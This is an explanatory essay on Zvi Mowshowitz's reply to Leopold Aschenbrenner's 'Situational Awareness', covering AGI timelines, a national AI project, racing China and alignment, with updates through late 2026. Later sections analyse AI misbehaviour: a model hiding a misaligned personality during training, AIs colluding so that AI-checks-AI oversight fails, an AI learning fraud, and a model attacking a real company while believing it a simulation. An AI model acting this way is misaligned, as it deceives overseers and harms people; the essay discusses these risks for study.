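# Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Leopold Aschenbrenner on the AGI race and a national AI project

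## The interview, the response and Aschenbrenner's case

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay on the future of artificial intelligence. He predicted that an AI able to do the work of a skilled office employee could exist by 2027, that far more powerful systems would follow within a year or so, and that the US government would eventually take charge of building them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded at length that month. Both men think that the companies building advanced AI guard it badly and that a close race to build it would probably end in disaster. They disagree about whether America should try to get there first and what it could do with a lead.

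Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19 as valedictorian. At OpenAI he worked on the superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and by June he was starting an investment firm. Mowshowitz was responding to *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and historians. Patel introduces Aschenbrenner as a friend from whom he has learned much of what he knows about AI, but argues with him for a good part of the conversation.

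Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Aschenbrenner's marker for it is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm can employ as it would a human working from home. It joins calls, writes a first draft and revises it after feedback. Much of his argument depends on the possibility that such an AI could work as an AI researcher. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

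Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when they cannot check its work. The main method in 2024 was to have people rate a model's answers and to train the model towards the answers they liked. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the essay's chapter on the subject, Aschenbrenner gives an example of how this fails. A superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, and a human rater has to say whether the code hides a security hole. The rater cannot tell, and so has no basis for rewarding or penalizing the system.

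### The texts of June 2024

Aschenbrenner released the essay, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June, according to Kannegieter (2024) in Lawfare. It runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The interview, about four and a half hours long, accompanied it. Mowshowitz first posted quotations from the essay. On 10 June he published his reply to the interview, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Mowshowitz, 2024). He then published a follow-up, *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, which broke the essay's argument into separate claims and gave them rough probabilities.

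Aschenbrenner read a draft of the follow-up before it was published. After they discussed it, Mowshowitz concluded that their positions were much closer than he had realized. His reply to the interview came before that exchange, so a few of its sharper remarks may target views that Aschenbrenner holds with more qualifications than he seemed to on the podcast.

Mowshowitz's reply to the interview is a series of timestamped notes, each summarizing what one of the speakers said, with his comments indented underneath. Because the conversation deals more with the consequences of AGI than with whether it is near, he roughly accepts Aschenbrenner's technical forecast and argues about what would come of it. When he agrees that something follows, he often means only that it follows if the forecast is right. He gives his own, less confident view of the forecast in the follow-up. He also leaves out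 the part of the interview about Aschenbrenner's dismissal, which he wanted to cover together with other events at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz thanks Aschenbrenner for stating unpopular beliefs despite the personal consequences and calls him a "worthy opponent." In the same passage, he judges him "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about alignment and the loss of human control. He thinks Aschenbrenner is wrong enough to make what he calls sign errors, meaning policies that raise the danger they are supposed to lower. He finds the interview's section on alignment "super frustrating" and complains that Aschenbrenner lacks situational awareness.

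### Aschenbrenner's case

The argument begins with two steady trends. For almost a decade, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems has grown by about half an order of magnitude (a little more than threefold) a year. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, estimates that algorithms that use computing power more efficiently add as much again. Together, the two trends multiply to roughly a tenfold gain every year. He then adds what he calls "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent, such as letting it use a computer or think for longer. He told Patel that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, could think for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), or about three minutes at his own pace. A model that stayed coherent over a few million tokens would be doing months of work.

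On Aschenbrenner's rough scale, four years of this growth took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler, with GPT-2, to that of a smart high-school student, with GPT-4. Another jump of the same size by 2027 would produce something like a drop-in remote worker. He calls AGI by then "strikingly plausible". In the interview, he ties true AGI to a computing cluster that draws ten gigawatts, more than most US states use, and he projects that such a cluster will be running in 2028. He projects a trillion-dollar cluster, drawing over a fifth of US electricity production, for 2030.

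AI research would be among the first jobs to be automated. Aschenbrenner expects that by then there will be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency. He thinks this could take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year or two. The same systems would then solve the problems of robotics and speed up the rest of science and engineering.

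*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on rivalry with China, uses the 1991 Gulf War as a guide to what such a head start would be worth in a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, stealth and guided weapons, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be comparable to the coalition's. He thinks it would be enough to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

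He fears what a dictatorship would do with that power at home as well as abroad. A ruler with an obedient robotic police force and near-perfect lie detection would never have to face a coup or a revolt, and could make one party's version of the truth permanent. He says he prefers democracy here because he does not know what the right values are and wants to keep a system in which people can find out they were wrong.

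Aschenbrenner argues that governments will notice all this late and then react drastically, as they did with Covid. In February 2020 hardly anyone in office took the epidemic seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to change in about 2026 or 2027, and a government effort to build superintelligence, which he calls The Project, to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

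Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, modeled on the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than a military takeover of the laboratories. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. This could fairly be called soft nationalization, since the state would direct private laboratories through partnerships and contracts without formally seizing them. Aschenbrenner thinks it is necessary because no company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and because nobody should want a chief executive to have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the civilian benefits in return for staying out of the race.

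The last part of Aschenbrenner's argument is about safety. He regards alignment as unsolved but solvable, and expects people to muddle through, partly by having the first automated researchers work on aligning their successors. He admits that this period "sounds terrifying", with systems growing stranger every week and test results hard to interpret. The people in charge may need to stop. A country two months ahead of its rival would risk losing its lead if it stopped, but a country two years ahead could delay for six months, or switch much of its computing power to alignment research, and still be in front. This safety margin is one of his main reasons for wanting a lead.

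But the United States has to keep its lead. China has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build larger clusters. It could also steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who copies them run it) or algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for training better models). Aschenbrenner therefore proposes to lock down the laboratories first, build the large clusters in America, and offer China a deal once both sides can see who is going to win.

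### The argument he rejects and the one he holds

People can easily come away from all this with a much cruder argument, in which the race to superintelligence is all that matters and nobody can prevent it. In this version, America might lose and must win, and trying to win will not mean that all of humanity loses, so America should do everything in its power to win.

Aschenbrenner told Mowshowitz that this is not his argument. Mowshowitz examined it anyway, as a coherent position that someone might well hold. He agreed that the conclusion mostly follows if every premise is true, but he did not accept the premises. He argued that a race is a choice, and that people who assume it is inevitable help to make it so. His biggest objection was to the premise that trying to win would not itself destroy everyone.

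The argument that he thinks Aschenbrenner does hold has eight steps, and he answered each of them briefly in the follow-up.

| Aschenbrenner's argument, as Mowshowitz restates it | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, how people build it and what they do with it will be all that matters. | Yes. |
| 2. Superintelligence is inevitable. | Yes, over a longer period, but people could plausibly slow it down. |
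| 3. A close race between nations or laboratories almost certainly ends badly. | Yes. |
| 4. It would also be very bad if rivals got there first. | Yes, though less bad than Aschenbrenner thinks if they did not get everyone killed. |
| 5. Along the way weapons of mass destruction spread by default, perhaps to the point of chaos. | Yes, with somewhat less worry. |
| 6. Only nationalization, at least of the soft kind, can avoid a race. | "I don't know. This is the question." |
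| 7. With government-grade security, America can then keep its lead. | Yes, or at least security has to improve vastly. America does have a lead. |
| 8. America can use the lead as a safety margin and to negotiate from strength. | Not convinced, but better plans are hard to find. |

Aschenbrenner's argument differs from the crude one because he considers a close race a disaster in itself and wants a lead partly so that America has room to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees with a surprising amount of it, but mostly with the diagnosis that superintelligence matters enormously, close races are deadly and dangerous weapons will spread. He supports better security almost without reservation but holds back from endorsing the rest of what Aschenbrenner thinks America should do, so the two men are further apart than the number of points they agree on suggests.

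### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says repeatedly that he is forecasting The Project, not campaigning for it. "My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," he writes in *Situational Awareness*. When Patel asked why America should not approach China cooperatively, he replied that much of the series was "primarily descriptive", and he later said he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project would be good.

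Yet the same chapter has a section headed "Why The Project is the only way", and it describes The Project as the only sane option. In the interview, Patel objected that nationalization is hard to reverse and asked why the country should not wait for more evidence. Aschenbrenner answered with both a forecast and a wish. He said he expected the government to move too late, as it had with Covid, and then that "ideally" it would nationalize early enough to lock things down.

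Most of this can be read as consistent if the government is going to step in whatever anyone wants, because one can dislike that prospect and still recommend that it step in early and competently. A late section of the chapter argues roughly this, under a heading that describes The Project as inevitable and its quality as an open question. But Aschenbrenner uses the same reasons to predict government involvement and to justify it. He thinks a startup's inability to keep out Chinese spies will persuade officials to act, and also that it makes them right to do so. Mowshowitz noticed this shift while annotating the interview, where Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that the government project is good but at other points essentially says that nothing else will do.

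Aschenbrenner's forecast should be judged separately from his recommendation. A government takeover in 2028 would prove the forecast right but would not show that the takeover was wise. If no takeover came, the forecast would be wrong, but he might still be right that private companies should not hold such power. Mowshowitz's worry about self-fulfilling prophecy also applies with some force to Aschenbrenner's essay, because officials in either country might read it as advice.

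### Where they part

Most of the argument depends on timing. Mowshowitz points out that little would change if AGI arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, but that if AI is not about to start accelerating its own development, there is no case for The Project and no government would attempt it. He would still want better security at the laboratories and faster permits for power plants, even if AGI were nowhere in sight.

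Aschenbrenner is sure that the national security establishment will recognize the importance of AGI and take control, while Mowshowitz thinks it might not do so until it can no longer make the decisions. Aschenbrenner has almost no hope of an agreement with China unless America negotiates from an overwhelming lead. Mowshowitz thinks a deal would be hard to reach, but that it would be crazy, given the stakes, not to try very hard for one.

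The other cruxes depend most on how difficult alignment is. Mowshowitz writes that a lot of his conclusions would change if he shared Aschenbrenner's optimism about it, and he believes Aschenbrenner's would change if Aschenbrenner were pessimistic enough. Aschenbrenner treats alignment as an engineering problem that can be solved with time and effort, so a longer lead improves the odds. Mowshowitz thinks people have to solve it on the first attempt, and then find a way to keep humans in charge while they compete with one another using obedient AIs. If he is right, America could finish two years ahead, spend both years on safety and still lose control of the AI it had built.

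## AGI timelines and a government takeover of AI development

Mowshowitz did not challenge the forecast in his reply to the interview. In the follow-up, he put rough numbers on it, and most of his doubt was about a single step.

Mowshowitz thought there was an 85% chance that the input trends would continue until computing power runs into physical limits. By inputs he meant things like the computing power that companies invest and the steady fall in a model's prediction error. Even if those trends did continue, he thought there was only about a 50% chance that they would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expects. He called the 50% estimate one of the most important numbers in the analysis, but said he was not firmly committed to it because every answer he tried sounded crazy.

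The left axis of Aschenbrenner's graph measures effective computing power, and the right axis gives the equivalent stages of human development, from preschooler upward. Anyone can extend the line to 2027 and read off the computing power, but the line doesn't show how much an AI needs before it can do research. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, who made the same objection. Yudkowsky agreed that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because people are too ignorant to rule it out.

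Mowshowitz did not give a date for either of his percentages. For timing, he pointed to his own question on the prediction market Manifold, where traders in June 2024 gave a 33% chance that a drop-in remote worker would exist by the end of 2027. He thought the deadline was short and a lot could go wrong, but he accepted Aschenbrenner's description of the timeline as "strikingly plausible".

Mowshowitz's forecast of what happens after AGI is more aggressive than Aschenbrenner's. He gave a 90% chance that a drop-in worker capable of AI research would transform the world within a few years. In the interview, Patel asked why OpenAI doesn't hire every clever person it can find if more researchers mean more progress. Aschenbrenner answered that people are slow and expensive to train, whereas each copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned.

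In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Mowshowitz sided with Aschenbrenner. He argued that a laboratory that could keep adding AI researchers could waste 99% of their effort and still come out ahead, unless a rival had found a better method that also scaled. He also considered the past a poor guide. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so ever larger numbers of them have produced roughly steady progress, but if AI improves research faster than the remaining problems get harder, progress speeds up until that stops being true. Physical bottlenecks would slow the transition, but he could not see why it should take as long as Aschenbrenner says.

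### The forecasts in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

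The agents are not yet drop-in remote workers, because they need rescuing from two out of three assignments that last most of a day. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI itself maintains that humans are still central to AI development. The agents are also expensive, with some researchers running up bills of $23,000 a day, so the supply of chips will limit how many a company can use. Still, the success rate on the longer tasks rose by 22 percentage points in seven months. Another 14 months at that pace would take it to nearly 80% by the end of 2027. Progress may not be steady, and a job involves more than a series of one-day tasks, but Aschenbrenner's date looks much less eccentric than it did in 2024.

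A skeptic might reply that choosing experiments is harder than running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI's ability to choose them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts, and that efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

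Anthropic got a less impressive result when it tested whether models could pick which of two proposed AI safety experiments experienced researchers had preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other researchers agree with the experts' choices an estimated 77% of the time. The experts may be wrong about which proposals are better, but models do seem stronger when they can quickly correct their work using results than when they have to predict what will prove worthwhile.

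The evidence since 2024 favors Aschenbrenner on the question to which Mowshowitz gave roughly even odds. More computing power and better training have produced systems that do a growing share of real AI research. Mowshowitz's claim that everything after AGI will happen faster than Aschenbrenner says remains untested, because no AI yet does a researcher's whole job.

Aschenbrenner has not changed his timeline. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter dated 24 November in which he makes that prediction and tells investors that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way. He sells a fund built on the forecast, so his confidence is weak evidence for it.

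In 2024 Patel reminded Aschenbrenner that some investors were right about the internet but still lost money because they got the timing wrong. Aschenbrenner replied that not blowing up was "task number one and two". Mowshowitz commented that the more leverage an investor uses, the more he depends on getting the timing and the details right. In July 2026 semiconductor stocks fell, and lenders to Aschenbrenner's fund, named Situational Awareness after his essay, demanded more collateral. The fund, with reported leverage of up to 400%, sold its leveraged stock holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, and its assets dropped from $45 billion to about $10 billion, as Son reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026). By early August it had returned to the market with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost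 most of its value* (2026). It lost 67% in July but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, and it has stopped borrowing. The loss supports Mowshowitz's remark about leverage, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast about AI, just as the fund's earlier gains of more than 1,000% did not prove it. A month of falling share prices is very weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

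### Whether governments would notice in time

Aschenbrenner bases his comparison with Covid partly on his own failed prediction. In early 2020 he expected the authorities to let the virus spread until the hospitals collapsed, but they shut down the country instead.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Aschenbrenner about how the government responded to Covid. In his account, many people could see by February 2020 what was coming, including Aschenbrenner, who bet against the stock market. The government acted well after it was too late, and only once people had started cancelling events themselves. Even then, he thinks, its record on testing and vaccine distribution shows that it put many other priorities ahead of the virus. He saw the same pattern in June 2024 in the response to H5N1 bird flu, which was spreading through American livestock while the farm lobby got testing shut down. A government can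 survive responding late to a virus, but he argues that if AGI arrived on Aschenbrenner's schedule, officials who responded that late would find that they were no longer in charge.

The two men also read the Second World War differently. Aschenbrenner told Patel that about half of GDP went to war production and that the United States borrowed more than 60% of GDP, to show what states do when they grasp the stakes. Mowshowitz replied that most of the Allied spending came after the fighting had started, although many people had seen the war coming. He wrote that things would have gone very differently if Britain and France had spent in 1938 as everyone spent in 1940. America also knew the stakes before Pearl Harbor, but behaved quite differently afterwards. The history supports both Aschenbrenner's claim that a frightened government can do a great deal and Mowshowitz's claim that governments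 become frightened late. Aschenbrenner partly concedes Mowshowitz's point, since he told Patel that it matters a lot whether officials take AGI seriously two years ahead or only once AI is already improving itself.

Patel added that outsiders might not see AGI coming. A laboratory with an automated researcher would have good reason to use it only for making better automated researchers. The public would see only a slightly better office assistant before a superintelligence appeared. Aschenbrenner expected a more gradual change, with AI taking over office jobs, then instructing factory workers through earpieces, then running robots. Mowshowitz agreed with Patel, because a company short of chips and wary of the security services would have strong reasons to avoid visible uses. He wrote that if he ran such a laboratory, he would be foolish not to consider whether he wanted the government to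 take over the laboratory or the laboratory to take over the government.

So far, OpenAI has been open about its progress. It has published estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research, and in September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Officials have therefore had public warning. But OpenAI decides what it publishes, and Patel worries about a later stage, when a company would have much more to lose by being candid.

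In the follow-up, Mowshowitz put the chance that both the American and Chinese governments would wake up in time at no more than 70% if Aschenbrenner's timelines are roughly right, and he worried that even this was foolishly high. He also gave about a 70% chance to some form of soft nationalization in America if the timelines and the rest of the model hold. The two figures should not be multiplied, because the nationalization estimate already allows for the American government waking up too late or never getting the authority to act, and the other estimate also covers the Chinese government.

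Seventy percent is high for something most people in Washington had barely discussed. Patel said that when he asked AI policy people there about nationalization, they told him it was very hard and listed the legal obstacles. When he asked whether those obstacles would still hold for superintelligence, they said they guessed it would be nationalized.

### Who would hold superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement begins with the cost of the clusters. If the decisive cluster costs $100 billion or more, only two or three companies will have one, and a company six months ahead may be the only one that matters. Patel compared such a company to a fertilizer manufacturer, which causes no trouble even though its product could have leveled ancient Rome. Aschenbrenner replied that a fertilizer manufacturer cannot overthrow the US government, but a company with superintelligence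 quite plausibly could. He argued that two or three such companies would race each other, and he does not believe the government would stand by.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government has a better record than the AI laboratories. Its checks and balances have lasted more than 200 years, while the laboratories' internal controls worked badly in what he calls their first stress test, the struggle over OpenAI's board in November 2023. Congress would have to appropriate the trillions of dollars The Project needs, and ideally would confirm the project's leader. The courts and the First Amendment would still apply. Allies would have a say, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Developers would also train the AIs to follow the Constitution, so that they would refuse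 unlawful orders as generals must.

Patel objected that a president could stage a coup by the same means as a chief executive, and he named Donald Trump, whom he considered most likely to win the coming election. He also asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian state by handing the most important technology in the world to a top-down government.

Mowshowitz thinks both of them assume conditions that superintelligence would already have ended. Congress controls spending, and judges can stop a president, because the people with the weapons obey them. "The guns that matter in this future are the ASIs," he wrote. He asked whether members of Congress would have the keys to these systems and, if not, whether they would feel able to restrain anyone. The long record that Aschenbrenner relies on comes from a time when every soldier and official was a human who could refuse an order.

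Mowshowitz was even blunter about the Constitution. Training AIs to follow it "absolutely will not work, even if you succeeded technically", he wrote. He left the proof as an exercise for the reader, but at least one argument is easy to supply. A general's duty to refuse unlawful orders protects the country because there are many generals, each with a separate conscience. An army of AIs trained by the same process would all interpret the law the same way, and whoever controls the training could change that interpretation for all of them at once.

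Aschenbrenner's position is also less naive than the slogan. Later in the interview he said that people would have to work out a new constitution for a world with AI police and an AI military, and Mowshowitz welcomed this as a far more sensible plan. In the follow-up, he estimated that if humans solved alignment and stayed in charge, there would be about a 5% chance of an outcome close to today's institutions. On the same assumption, he gave up to a 50% chance of something recognizable as a rules-based system, with votes on the big questions and considerable personal freedom.

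But his argument also counts against Patel's preference for private companies. A laboratory that kept control of superintelligence would soon stop being a private actor and become the government. Mowshowitz therefore concedes that if Aschenbrenner is right that only a handful of laboratories matter, the state has to step in at least far enough to prevent that. But he doubts that The Project would put the state in command. The more details he heard, the more it sounded to him like a private effort that hands its results to the government. Aschenbrenner's model is Boeing, which Mowshowitz thinks has been hollowing itself out for years in a way that a real arm of the government could not have got away with. He asked who would feel in charge if that is all The Project amounts to.

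Aschenbrenner expects the final stretch before AGI to leave no time for careful rulemaking, and he values current safety rules mainly for the warnings they provide. Mowshowitz replied that if there will be no time later, the government should set up a deliberate regulatory regime now. At a minimum, he argued, it needs to be able to see what the laboratories are doing and to intervene. He compared this with monetary policy, where a central bank that adjusts interest rates too late has to move them much further than one that acted early. Similarly, a government that refuses modest rules today may end up imposing crude ones in a panic. His conclusion seems to follow from Aschenbrenner's own beliefs, and it would still be sensible if AGI took until 2035.

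### The federal record since 2024

In November 2024, months after the essay was published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something like The Project. Its annual report recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The report suggested long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which is close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner describes. Congress has not created such a program.

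In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests to the federal government. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. In his order, he compared the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the program applies AI to science and leaves companies in charge of building the most advanced models.

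The closest thing to a national arrangement with those companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that they signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title does not mean that Washington has adopted Aschenbrenner's view of the future. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

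Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to change in 2026 or 2027, which looks roughly right. He expected The Project by 2027 or 2028. That could still happen, but very little of it exists yet. The companies have not merged their efforts, and their researchers have not moved to a secure government site. Mowshowitz had warned that there are levels of waking up, and that noticing a problem is far from treating it as the only one. The accord is near the lowest of those levels. It moves towards the visibility he wanted, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and nobody knows what the government would do if a company withdrew its voluntary agreement to be audited.

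## Racing China to gain time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants America to be far enough ahead of China that it can slow down without being overtaken. He prefers this to the obvious alternative, a treaty in which both countries agree to go slowly, because he thinks either side could break such a treaty too easily. He would negotiate only after America had won the lead.

### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

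Aschenbrenner explained the problem to Patel by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he said, because cutting warheads from 60,000 to 10,000 left both sides in a stable position. A country that secretly went back up to 20,000 would gain nothing, since its rival could still destroy it. A treaty that banned nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because a single hidden bomb would upset the balance. Arms-control specialists call this kind of sudden cheating "breakout". His other example was Germany, which rapidly built a modern air force between the wars, after European countries had disarmed.

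He thinks an AI treaty would be like the ban. If two countries agreed to stop just short of AGI, either could break the agreement by letting its AI start improving itself, and a three-month lead might then be enough to win. Each government would know that the other could do this.

Patel objected that data centers are easier to watch than warheads. Satellites can see them, their electricity use reveals them, and because they can't move, a cruise missile could destroy one. Aschenbrenner thought this made the situation worse, because China would have an enormous incentive to strike first if it knew that an American cluster was about to produce a decisive advantage. He thought America could protect the cluster only by threatening nuclear retaliation, as it did for West Berlin around 1960.

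He would therefore wait until America had a clear lead and then offer China terms in the spirit of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. China would get a share of the benefits, and the two countries would hold computing power in a fixed ratio, which each side's AIs would help enforce. America would promise not to use superintelligence against China.

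### Mowshowitz's case for trying

Mowshowitz agrees that a treaty would be very hard, but in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* he criticizes Aschenbrenner for giving up on one so readily. The temptation to break out of a treaty depends on what each side expects the winner to do. If both expect the winner to impose permanent dominance, neither can safely trust an agreement, but a mainly defensive rivalry would be easier to manage. He also thinks people have barely explored monitoring. He points out that data centers are large physical structures, although he has no foolproof plan for watching them.

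Monitoring has weaknesses that follow from Aschenbrenner's own forecast. Inspectors can't tell from satellite images whether the chips in a building are serving customers or training a new model, because the same chips can do both. And if algorithms keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year, a model that needs a ten-gigawatt cluster today would need only one gigawatt in two years, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Monitoring might therefore gain only a few years, but that is what Aschenbrenner hopes to get from a lead.

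Mowshowitz also doubts that China would welcome the offer. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would accept out of self-interest, but Mowshowitz thinks its leaders would see their interest very differently. The terms would fix America in first place, which he calls humiliating, and China would have to trust the country that had just beaten it. He would still make the offer if America ever got that far ahead. If cooperation proves impossible, he thinks America is more likely than China to be the unwilling party.

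In the follow-up, he put the chance that no good deal exists at about 60%, and the chance that the two countries fail to reach one at 80%. Those figures imply that they would miss a good deal half the time one exists, which he partly blamed on America's habit of blowing up favorable offers "in fits of pique". He gave at least a 50% chance that an agreement could hold in theory once both sides understood the incentives.

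Mowshowitz strongly prefers an American win to a Chinese one, but he is much more afraid that nobody wins. He gave a 70% chance that America would be more responsible than China about alignment, but only a "generous" 30% chance that the difference would be large enough for its conduct to count as responsible. He gave about a 25% chance that a Chinese victory would be dystopian by his standards and an American one would not.

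### Cooperation between agents who reason alike

Mowshowitz suspects that much of the disagreement is about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He thinks Aschenbrenner's essay mostly relies on causal decision theory, which judges each option by its effects while treating everyone else's choice as fixed. Two countries that reason this way will both race if they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they race than if they both hold back.

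Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped to develop, accounts for the possibility that the other side is reasoning in the same way. An agent who knows that its opponent reasons as it does can't expect to race while the opponent holds back, because both will reach the same conclusion. Either both race or both hold back, and the second outcome is better.

This idea probably doesn't apply well to real governments. Washington and Beijing are not copies of each other, and neither can inspect how the other decides. A president who held back because he assumed that Xi Jinping reasoned as he did would endanger the country if he was wrong. Mowshowitz is right that people often cooperate where basic game theory predicts they won't, but reputation, repeated dealings and inspections explain much of that without a new theory. The idea may apply better to superintelligent AIs, which worries Mowshowitz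 because AIs that could cooperate in this way might act as a single agent, and plans that rely on one AI to check another would then fail.

His case is stronger without the decision theory. The dilemma exists only if a country gains by racing while the other holds back. A government that believed a hurried superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its own citizens, would have little reason to race. It would mainly need assurance that the other government believed this too. So whether a treaty could hold depends partly on how hard alignment is and whether the people in charge know how hard it is.

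### What a lead could buy

Aschenbrenner told Patel that companies in a close race have no room to hold back for three months or put 90% of their computing power into alignment research. Mowshowitz replied that the extra time from a lead helps only if the leader spends it on safety, and only if alignment is hard enough to need that time but can be solved within a few years. If a few years of work won't solve it, he argued, everyone loses anyway.

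The argument also assumes that work done at the end, with the most capable models, is worth far more than work done now. Otherwise the laboratories could start today. Mowshowitz partly accepts this. He gave about a 60% chance that a solution, if people can find one, will require time near the end.

Aschenbrenner thinks alignment falls in that middle range. Humans would have to align the first automated researchers themselves. Training AIs on long tasks would make this harder, because an AI that learns by trial and error to make money may discover that fraud works. Developers would add side constraints, such as not lying and not breaking the law, and penalize violations. They would need new methods once the work became too complicated to check, but the early systems would probably reason in plain English that people could read. Within a year or so, much stranger and more capable systems would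 replace them. By then the automated researchers would be helping to align their successors.

Mowshowitz gave about a 20% chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, even a very hard one, and a 5% chance that side constraints humans can understand would be enough for superintelligence. Rating an AI's answers teaches it to get good ratings, which produces good behavior only if the raters notice everything that matters and the AI applies the right lesson in situations unlike its training.

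Mowshowitz also calls alignment perhaps the worst possible task to delegate to an AI, because it is so complex and can fail in so many ways. People would have to judge solutions they couldn't have found themselves, and he doesn't believe that judging a solution is easier than finding one in the cases that matter most. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, described one way it could go wrong, in which a model develops a second, misaligned personality and learns to hide it during training. The laboratory then has the model work on its own code, with access to its servers.

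Mowshowitz thinks people have to align superintelligence on the first try, without the chance to learn from failure that engineers usually have. They also won't know in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, and they can probably pause only once. A leader who pauses too early may use up the safety margin before it is needed.

A model trained never to attack real companies might, during a security test, wrongly decide that a real company is part of a simulation. The rule would not stop it from attacking, because it would believe that it was obeying the rule. A failure like that would support Mowshowitz's doubts about side constraints. But if the model is too weak to do much harm and doesn't hide what it did, people can study the failure and try to correct it, which is how Aschenbrenner expects progress to happen. Mowshowitz worries that people would not get that chance with a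 superintelligence.

### Phase two and secret alignment research

Even if alignment were solved and every AI did what its owner told it to, people would only have reached what Mowshowitz calls phase two. Companies, political parties and countries would still compete, and an owner who let an AI act quickly and without supervision would tend to beat one who insisted on approving every step. This could end badly even if nobody wanted AIs in charge, because each owner would give up a little more control to keep up with the others, until humans were no longer making the decisions.

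Aschenbrenner told Patel that each political party should have its own superintelligence, so that people with different values could keep arguing and correcting mistakes. Mowshowitz sees the appeal, but he thinks the factions would by default hand everything over to their AIs. He is more hopeful about phase two than about alignment, and gives humans about a 75% chance of getting through it if they have fully solved alignment and can keep the superintelligences contained while asking them what to do next.

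Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner also disagree about whether to share alignment research. Patel pointed out that a dictatorship could use it to make its own AIs obedient, and asked whether America should keep it secret. Aschenbrenner said yes, at least in a world with a democratic coalition. One successful alignment technique, training on human ratings, also made chatbots much more useful.

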